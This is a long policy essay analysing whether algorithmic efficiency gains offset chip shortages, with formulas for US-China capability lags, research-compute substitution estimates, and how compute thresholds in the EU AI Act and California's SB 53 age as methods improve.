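In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that algorithmic gains come mostly from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest.

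Upgrading both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The improvements overlap, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, so a developer that adds up the advertised savings of many methods will overestimate the total.

The experiment's result is encouraging for a developer with few chips, because better data helped a great deal in very small training runs. Patel and Han suspect that it helps less in large ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount and does best on carefully chosen text, whereas a large model can learn from nearly everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Most of the datasets in the experiment were also selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit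 to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of text.

Patel and Han add that measuring work on models by the compute it saves undervalues that work. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A developer without the chips for a larger run gets little from such advances.

The estimates now look like this:

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What the figure covers |
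|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Ho's guess for all stages of training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Leading models, assuming equal gains at every scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Extrapolation that follows the growth of compute to 2023 |
| Forethought | 1.9-fold | Constant compute of 10^18 FLOP |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Public recipes and data at up to 10^19 FLOP |

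The lower figures come from controlled experiments, which leave out secret methods, data that companies commission and most of what happens after initial training. The higher figures cover more of these but can also include gains that come from scale rather than better methods. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can probably expect gains somewhere between the lower and higher figures.

Reinforcement learning is the largest omission from the experiments. No published curve relates its benefit to compute, but Forethought thinks the benefit depends on scale to some extent. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes, and small models trained this way stop improving much sooner than large ones. A developer that already has a large model, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1, can still do reinforcement learning with little compute.

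### The compute behind past discoveries

Discovering a method may take very little compute, even if the method needs a great deal of compute to be useful. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their models on one machine with eight chips, which was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

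Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost none, because they produce mathematically identical results faster, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. If a regulator had limited every project to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 in either case. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that America's rivals probably have enough hardware for current research.

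This is the strongest evidence for the second premise, but it has important gaps. Half of the methods may not account for half of the benefit. The totals also leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones, and most of the later checks that a method still helps in a large model. Many ideas fail those checks. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's six test runs for V3 used around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, some 15,000 times as much as the experiments in the Transformer paper.

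Compute requirements are also rising. Barnett finds that they grew 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed a measurable amount of compute. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Part of this growth may have happened only because researchers had more chips available. Researchers with fewer chips would presumably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

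In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the biggest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, objects that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs now take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have. The Transformer's history supports Davidson, since its advantage was already large at the scale available to its inventors. Evidence for Josephson's view would be a method whose advantage appears only at 10^24 FLOP, but a developer limited to small experiments would not know it had missed such a method.

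A company like DeepSeek is more likely to be limited by the number of experiments it can run than by the size of any one. With the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips, it could run 20 projects of 1,000 chips each if it did nothing else, while a rival with 400,000 chips could run 400. Companies allocate compute as if the number of experiments matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The paper reports similar proportions for Chinese companies. At those proportions, a developer that lost half its research and development chips couldn't protect its experiments by cutting back on final runs.

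### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer with fewer chips might compensate with more or better researchers, who would choose experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1.

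Suppose that researchers and chips carry equal weight, and a company has 100 times as many researchers as before but the same number of chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2, the company's research effort grows 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, but would never fully double however many people the company hired.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline model measures research compute in raw FLOP and gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers can readily substitute for compute. The other model measures how many near-frontier-scale experiments each company could run and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but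 this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages as frontier models grew. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is raw compute, they shifted spending towards what had become cheaper, as buyers of substitutes do. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, companies spent a larger share on them even as they became more expensive, because they could not do without them.

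Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, and their figures for research compute are guesses. They took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year which implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research compute as on training, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant across companies and years, but nobody knows whether it was.

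The assumption is a particular problem for the model of frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, controlling for training compute also fixes research compute, and the estimate reflects only how the number of employees changed with relative prices. The low σ is therefore poor evidence that researchers can't substitute for experiments. The high σ rests on better data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

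### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make compute matter less. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the research workforce is H + AK/c, where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute available to run AI researchers, c is the compute each one needs, and A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who may then find further improvements. A developer's discoveries would thus enlarge its research workforce even if its stock of chips stayed fixed.

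Some of the work also seems suited to automation at small scale. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by simply trying alternatives and measuring the results.

A larger workforce helps less if σ is low, because more AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips to run their experiments. Better methods would not shorten the wait if each experiment had to match the frontier model, because they would make that model harder to match in the same proportion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. The limited data suggest that software progress could not keep accelerating on its own if experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. *Efficiency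 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of AI research, leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how close AI research was to speeding itself up with no growth in compute or human labour. By their rough calculation, this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated that the actual figure had been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared and was rising. At 9 percent, a developer with a fixed number of chips would benefit from using AI to do research, but its progress would not keep accelerating without more compute.

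Automating research may also remove an advantage that developers short of chips now have. Export controls on chips don't limit how many talented people a Chinese company can hire, and human researchers need chips only for their experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. As that share grows, a company with twenty times as many chips can run twenty times as many AI researchers of the same quality, as well as more experiments.

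Automated research therefore seems likely to make an additional chip more valuable to a developer that wants the best model it can get, whichever estimate of σ is right. The chip can run another AI researcher if researchers can replace experiments, or an experiment that existing researchers are waiting for if they can't. A developer might instead pay to use AI researchers that a foreign company runs on its own chips, but only while that company is willing and allowed to sell to it.

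## Whether shared efficiency gains change who is ahead

One half of the efficiency argument's fourth premise is that a developer short of chips improves its relative position when its research finds a better method. Whether it does depends mostly on who else can use the method. A gain is shared if all developers can use it, and private if it stays with one developer or works only on that developer's hardware.

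### One gain, two effects

A better method reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. It also lets every developer, including the largest, train a better model with the compute it already has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) calls these the access effect and the performance effect.

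The paper illustrates the two effects with three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, spend a good deal without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are academics, small groups and individuals. The paper gives them no budgets, so this example assumes 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP respectively, with everyone's methods improving fourfold a year. A hypothetical "Capability X" needs 4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The large investor reaches it after one year, the secondary actor after 2.7 years and the compute-limited actor after six. By then the large investor's effective compute is about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, still 1,000 times the compute-limited actor's, as it was at the start.

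The ratio never moves because the multiplier h appears in both developers' effective compute and cancels:

hC(leader) / hC(follower) = C(leader) / C(follower)

Capabilities therefore spread, but the leader still reaches each new one first and may have a monopoly on its benefits until the others catch up.

Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors have equal access to improvements, and that nobody can use the capabilities of a model someone else trained. None of these assumptions holds for the United States and China. American companies have raised their spending and keep many methods secret, while Chinese developers are accused of distilling American models. The paper's "compute efficiency" also includes cheaper and faster chips, which export controls are meant to keep from China. The result for algorithms is still a useful baseline because each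 departure from the assumptions can be added separately.

### From a ratio to a lag in months

Most commentary on the race between the two countries measures it in months. To convert a ratio into months, let Q be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and suppose that both grow by the same factor every year. Let g be the natural logarithm of that factor. The lag, L, is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. Since then the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of e^(gL), which must equal Q. Therefore

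L = ln(Q) / g

Suppose a leader has eight times as many chips as the follower, and both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year. If shared methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and the follower is about 12 months behind. If they improve sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower is about 9 months behind.

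With faster-improving methods, the follower is nine months behind instead of twelve, but the leader's advantage has not shrunk, since Q is 8 in both cases. The whole field is improving faster, so nine months now bring as much progress as twelve did at the slower pace. A shorter lag is therefore poor evidence that efficiency is helping the follower catch up.

A sudden shared gain distorts the lag even more. Suppose methods normally improve sixfold a year, and then a discovery quadruples both developers' effective compute overnight. The follower now has half the effective compute the leader had the day before, a level the leader passed only three months earlier. The lag has dropped from nine months to three, even though the leader made the same jump. It stays at three months until the follower reaches the leader's old level, then climbs back to nine over the following six months.

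Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several other companies followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports a research institute's finding that DeepSeek's R1 equalled the most advanced American AI in February 2025. Anyone who measured the lag that month may have measured it when it was near its smallest.

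### Keeping a gain private

A private gain does change Q. If the follower in the nine-month example finds a fourfold improvement that the leader doesn't have, Q falls from 8 to 2 and the lag shrinks from nine months to about three. Once the leader adopts the method, Q is 8 again.

How much the follower benefits therefore depends on how long the method stays private. If the follower publishes it, the leader has to check that the method works at its own scale and train a new model before it benefits too. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for the training run. So a published gain may give its inventor an advantage for little more than one generation of models.

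To overtake the leader, a follower would need private efficiency gains of more than eightfold. At three- to sixfold a year, the whole field needs 14 to 23 months to make that much progress. The follower would have to make it alone, while also keeping up with everyone else and preventing the results from leaking.

Chinese developers mostly don't try to keep their methods private. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, of the newsletter Exponential View, joined a group that spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. Their essay *Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competition* (published by Huxiu in a slightly shortened translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, 2026) describes companies that compete fiercely but still publish papers, release their models and lose researchers to one another. Within about a year of DeepSeek introducing multi-head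 latent attention, Moonshot, Z.AI and Ant Group were building it into their own models. ByteDance, which has far more money and computing power than the others, is the main exception to this openness. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* also calls the labs' efficiency breakthroughs genuine and mostly open-source, although its author suspected that such visits serve the companies' marketing.

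Openness makes sense for companies that are each short of chips for experiments, because each can use the results of the others' experiments without having to run them. But American companies get those results too. Publishing may help the companies that are short of chips gain on one another or survive together, but it can't do much to reduce the American lead unless American companies fail to use what they read.

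The leader's secrecy lengthens the follower's lag. If the follower learns each of the leader's methods six months late, and methods improve sixfold a year, the follower's methods are always about 2.4 times (√6) less efficient. An eightfold gap in chips then becomes a nearly twentyfold gap in effective compute, and the lag grows from nine months to 13. A six-month delay is plausible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release, with little public information to go on.

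It is disputed whether the follower is likely to find more than its share of new methods. Scarce compute may push it to look harder, and it loses less when an experiment fails because its training runs are smaller. But the leader can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts the salaries of junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also points out that Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, and concludes that companies with more compute probably innovate faster. That seems right for the largest advances, though DeepSeek's record shows that new methods also pass from followers to leaders.

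### Why the gap might narrow anyway

Even if Q never changes, the difference between the two developers' models may stop mattering. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. At the ceiling, the performance effect no longer benefits the leader, but the access effect still helps everyone else catch up. The task itself can also set a ceiling. A device that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands doesn't get more useful when its speech model learns rare words.

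MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson make a broader case for convergence in the working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). They compare a leading model, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms. The gap between their training losses widens at first and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing.

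The power law used earlier for the removable part of the loss, A × x^(−α), shows why:

gap in loss = A × x(follower)^(−α) × (1 − Q^(−α))

The last bracket can't exceed 1, however large Q becomes, because the leader can't remove more than all of the removable loss. The follower's removable loss falls every year, so the gap must eventually shrink.

With Q fixed at 8 and effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the gap in loss shrinks by 13 percent a year if α is 0.05 and by a third if α is 0.15. The lag stays at nine months in both cases. In the MIT comparison, if hardware improves twofold every two years and algorithms twofold every eight months, the gap is widest after 10 years with α at 0.05 and after 3.4 years with α at 0.15, so the eventual narrowing is much more certain than its timing.

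But the gap in capability may not shrink with the gap in loss. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a constant Q gives a constant difference in capability even as the two developers' losses converge.

The MIT researchers acknowledge that their model may fail where AI learns from synthetic or specially chosen data and goes beyond imitating people. There is a limit to how well AI can predict human-written text, but no comparable limit is in sight for research, programming or hacking. They also make an exception for adversarial settings, where a small difference in performance can decide who wins. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for routine uses such as translation, where customers already accept weaker models, and weakest for the uses that worry governments most.

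### What makes a lead grow, or count for more

In a longer version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) drop the assumption of constant spending. Large investors have historically increased their compute faster than others, which widens the gap regardless of algorithmic progress. If the leader multiplies its chips by 3.5 in a year and the follower by 2.5, an eightfold gap becomes 11-fold. Efficiency gains that grow with scale also favour the leader. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, replacing LSTMs with Transformers would turn an eightfold difference in chips into about an 18-fold difference in LSTM-equivalent compute.

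AI that does research could also turn more chips into better methods. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because research is hard to divide into parallel tasks. If the follower's methods improved threefold a year, the leader's would improve about eightfold at 1.9 times the speed. Without sharing, Q would then grow 2.7-fold a year from this cause alone. Sharing would undo much of that growth. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

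Some contests make a constant lead more valuable. If customers find it hard to switch, the first company with a good model may keep them after rivals catch up. In zero-sum competition, an actor gains only by outdoing an opponent. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage is enough to win, and opposing lawyers in a case.

If competition is zero-sum and a developer's payoff depends only on its effective compute relative to a rival's, a shared efficiency gain changes neither the payoff nor the value of an extra chip. A developer that would have paid $60,000 for a smuggled chip before the discovery will still pay $60,000 after it, however large the gain. For a developer or government that cares only about relative position, shared efficiency gains therefore don't substitute for ungoverned compute.

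The number of models at work matters as well as their quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that Chinese models may match American ones individually while the United States, with roughly ten times the compute, can deploy proportionally more AI "employees". If the United States can run 10 million of them and China 1 million, a shared method that doubles inference efficiency raises these figures to 20 million and 2 million. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 9 million to 18 million. The ratio is probably the better guide to how well a country can defend its computer networks against an opponent's AI attackers, whereas the economic benefit of extra workers depends on their absolute number.

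### Compute ratios and lags in 2026

Most estimates put America's compute advantage over China at between six and ten times. Azhar and Petrovic write that American compute was three times China's in 2023 and nearly eight times by early 2026. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven times in *America and China*, an essay published by Freedom Frequency in November, and Parrack puts it at nine.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, projects the ratio under two American policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5, or to 3 if China makes many more chips. If Washington instead enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200, the ratio in 2027 is 12 rather than 6. By 2030 it rises to 17 or falls to 5, depending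 on how many chips China makes. Rhodium considers a muddled course between the two policies most likely.

The lag formula converts these ratios into months. The calculations below assume that both sides use the same methods and that each side's compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Ratio | Source | Lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | Lag if methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Parrack, for leading companies | 7 months | 6 months |
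| 7 | Freedom Frequency | 12 months | 9 months |
| 8 | Azhar and Petrovic | 12 months | 9 months |
| 9 | Parrack, for the two countries | 13 months | 10 months |
| 12 | Rhodium Group, strict enforcement in 2027 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 17 | Rhodium Group, strict enforcement and weak Chinese production in 2030 | 17 months | 13 months |

Observers generally put the actual lag between models at the lower end of this range or below it. DeepSeek's own estimate is three to six months. Azhar and Petrovic cite an estimate of eight months from CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Volz and Metz (2026) report in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts usually say around six months. Wang says six to nine.

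An eight- or ninefold gap in compute is therefore easier to reconcile with a lag of only six to nine months. Shared methods alone would reduce the lag to between nine and 13 months, and errors in the compute ratio could account for the remaining few months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate that China's stock is equivalent to between 558,000 and 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. In the formula, that fivefold range changes the lag by seven to ten months.

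National totals may also be the wrong thing to compare, because no single company trains on a whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a fivefold American advantage and attributes a lag of three to six months partly to how both countries divide their compute. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent, a five- to tenfold gap. Parrack's figure of 3.5 is lower, but some gaps are larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

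The trend in the lag is harder to determine than its size. If the compute ratio rose from 3 to 8 between 2023 and early 2026, the lag should have grown by four to six months. Epoch AI finds no such growth on its index of capabilities. It guesses, without much confidence, that the gap in compute hasn't changed much either. That guess conflicts with a rise that large, though the two estimates partly measure different things, since Epoch AI relies on the compute of individual training runs. Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

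By late November 2026, commentators expected the lag to lengthen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, predicts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine as Washington and American companies block smuggling, rental and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives up to nine months. Under the formula, Rhodium's doubling of the ratio, from 6 to 12, would add three or four months. The loss of chips would therefore be enough to lengthen the lag from six months to about nine, even if blocking distillation had no effect.

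### Four to seven times more from each chip?

Azhar and Petrovic draw a bolder conclusion from similar figures, estimating that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. If American companies did not share this gain, efficiency would make up for most of an eightfold shortage of chips.

They reason from the compute available for training. At the end of 2025, they write, Chinese developers had about as much compute as American developers had at the end of 2023. Roughly half of it may have been serving customers, which left about as much for training as American developers had in mid-2023. If capability depends on compute in the usual way, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. They were three to eight months behind, so something else must have narrowed the gap.

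The translation doesn't show how that unexplained time was converted into a multiplier, but a simple calculation comes close. A delay of two to two and a half years, minus a lag of six to eight months, leaves 16 to 24 months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 3.4 to 6.3 in that time.

The problem with the baseline is that Azhar and Petrovic's scaling-law framework, as they state, treats training efficiency as roughly constant over time. Their calculation therefore compares a Chinese company that trained a model with the methods of late 2025 to an American company that had the same compute in 2023 and used the methods of 2023. Much of the difference is progress that both countries shared. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they are nine times as efficient after two years, which is more than the entire gain that Azhar and Petrovic are trying to explain.

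The lag formula removes the shared part. If Chinese methods have a private advantage of p, the ratio of effective compute is Q/p, and so

p = Q / e^(gL)

With Q at 8, a lag of six to eight months, and methods improving three- to sixfold a year, p lies between 1.3 and 2.9. Raising Q to 10, to allow for the compute that serves Chinese customers, gives 1.6 to 3.7. With Parrack's 3.5 for the leading companies, p is between 0.6 and 1.3, which would mean no clear Chinese advantage. (Azhar and Petrovic would object to the last figure, since they stress that China divides its compute among many more companies than the United States does.)

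Distillation could account for all of the remainder. In these calculations it counts as a gain for the follower alone, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but not close it. The saving varies greatly with the task. DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on R1's answers. The smaller model scored 83.9 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3 percent for R1, but 33.8 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Measuring the lag on the wrong benchmarks could therefore make a distilled model look much closer to the frontier than it is.

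If distillation tripled a Chinese company's effective compute, a p of 2.9 would reflect no advantage in methods. This does not prove that distillation had that effect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that analysts don't consider it the only explanation for Chinese progress, and the savings built into DeepSeek's architecture are real. The distinction matters because only an advantage in methods would last once the follower caught up. Anthropic, whose models are among those at issue, wants the US government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten controls on chips.

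Unreleased models bias the estimate in the same direction. Outsiders measure the lag from public models, so a stronger American model that its company hasn't released doesn't count. Parrack mentions one such model, whose release OpenAI cancelled over safety concerns. If counting unreleased models puts American companies three months further ahead, the true lag is nine to 11 months. With Q at 8, p is then between 0.7 and 1.8. Chinese companies may hold back models too, which would offset part of this correction.

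Azhar and Petrovic also cite prices. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro in May 2026, and Anthropic charged 28 times as much for Claude Opus 4.6, which they consider comparable in some respects. But a price includes a profit margin and depends on the size of the model as well as the efficiency of the methods. It also provides no information about training.

A better test would compare Chinese and American models released at the same time whose training compute is known. The closest available pair is DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released eight months later. This pair gives no sign that an American company trying to build an economical model needed several times as much compute as a Chinese company.

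## When efficiency brings a fixed capability within reach

Shared efficiency gains don't improve a developer's relative position, but they do bring it closer to any fixed level of capability. A group that wants a model able to give real help with a biological weapon doesn't need to outdo Google, so it loses nothing if Google learns the same methods. The group benefits from the access effect, by which any given capability takes less compute each year. A group willing to wait can therefore use algorithmic efficiency in place of extra chips.

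### How long the wait is

Suppose a capability needs N times as much training compute as an actor can spend, and better methods divide the requirement by a every year. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of a^t. The actor reaches the capability when a^t equals N, so

wait in years = ln(N) / ln(a)

An actor with 10^24 FLOP has about as much compute as 1,000 chips would perform in a month at the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run. If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, it needs 100 times more than the actor has (N = 100). The actor would have to wait 4.2 years if requirements fall threefold a year, or 2.6 years if they fall sixfold.

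An actor that multiplies its chips by m through evasion reduces N to N/m, which shortens the wait by ln(m)/ln(a) years. This saving does not depend on N, so tripling the chips saves the same time for an actor that starts 100 times short as for one that starts 10,000 times short.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait when N is 100 | Time saved by tripling the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 28 months |
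| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 6 months |

The faster methods improve, the less time an actor saves through evasion. The fourth premise supports the efficiency argument most strongly here, because an actor with a fixed goal and no deadline has little reason to evade just to reach it a few months sooner.

An actor that must succeed within D years has to multiply its chips by N/a^D. With N at 100 and a two-year deadline, it needs about 11 times as many chips if efficiency triples each year, but only 2.8 times as many if efficiency grows sixfold each year. Faster progress therefore makes evasion more feasible for an actor with a deadline, while reducing the need for it if the actor can wait.

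The extra chips also don't help until the compute requirement falls to a level the larger stock can meet. At the sixfold rate, an actor that plans to triple its stock can wait nearly two years before smuggling the chips, unless it expects the controls to tighten in the meantime.

Under this formula, the controls can still delay the actor. If its stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year, the wait falls to ln(N)/(ln(a) + ln(g)). If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the wait would be 2.3 years at the threefold rate and 1.7 years at the sixfold rate. Controls that froze the stock would therefore delay the actor by 23 months at the threefold rate and 10 months at the sixfold rate.

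### When the formula gives the wrong answer

A single value of a overstates the progress of an actor whose training runs are too small to benefit fully from better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but by only 1.1 at 10^20. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, an actor training with 10^22 FLOP would get a factor of about 1.8. Observers who measured the gain at the frontier would think the compute this actor needs had fallen by a factor of 4, more than twice the actual reduction.

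A small actor's wait is therefore probably closer to those in the upper rows of the table. Better training data may offset part of this, since it helped a lot in the smallest experiments.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed to use the model. A model the size of DeepSeek's larger V4 performs roughly 10^11 FLOP for each token it processes, or two operations for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses. A million tokens of advice on a laboratory procedure would take 10^17 FLOP, or a few minutes on one modern chip. An attack on computer networks could take much more. If 10,000 agents each processed 10 million tokens a day for 100 days, they would use 10^24 FLOP, as much as the actor in the example can use for training. An actor planning such an attack would still want more chips after training its model, unless better methods had also reduced the compute needed for inference.

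In other cases the actual wait is shorter than the formula implies. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised models can be dangerous at a small scale. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same year. Similar tools for designing biological molecules could help someone make a weapon. For a tool of that size, N is already below 1 for almost anyone with a few chips.

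An actor can also get the capability without training anything. The wait ends as soon as a developer publishes the parameters of a model that has the capability, or a thief copies them. As long as some company only months behind the frontier publishes its parameters, as DeepSeek did with V3, an actor who would otherwise wait years may wait only months. For such an actor, developers' decisions about what to release matter more than its own stock of chips.

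### Legal thresholds in a moving field

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, a safety law passed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations.

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Suppose lawmakers chose it because of what a model trained with that much compute could do at the time. Three years later, a developer could match that model with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or with 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP if it improved sixfold. Both models would fall below the threshold, so the legal presumption would not apply to them, although they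 would be as capable as the models that worried lawmakers in 2023.

The same threshold has become too strict relative to the frontier. Developers have more compute than they did in 2023, and Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models that are dangerous in absolute terms and also catches more that are unremarkable for their time.

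The clearest evidence that compute has become a poor guide to capability came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

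Kaplan's figure also implies a shorter wait for everyone else. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP. If a dangerous capability that seemed to need 10^27 FLOP actually needs 10^26, N is a tenth as large. The wait is then 2.1 years shorter at the threefold annual rate and 1.3 years shorter at the sixfold rate.

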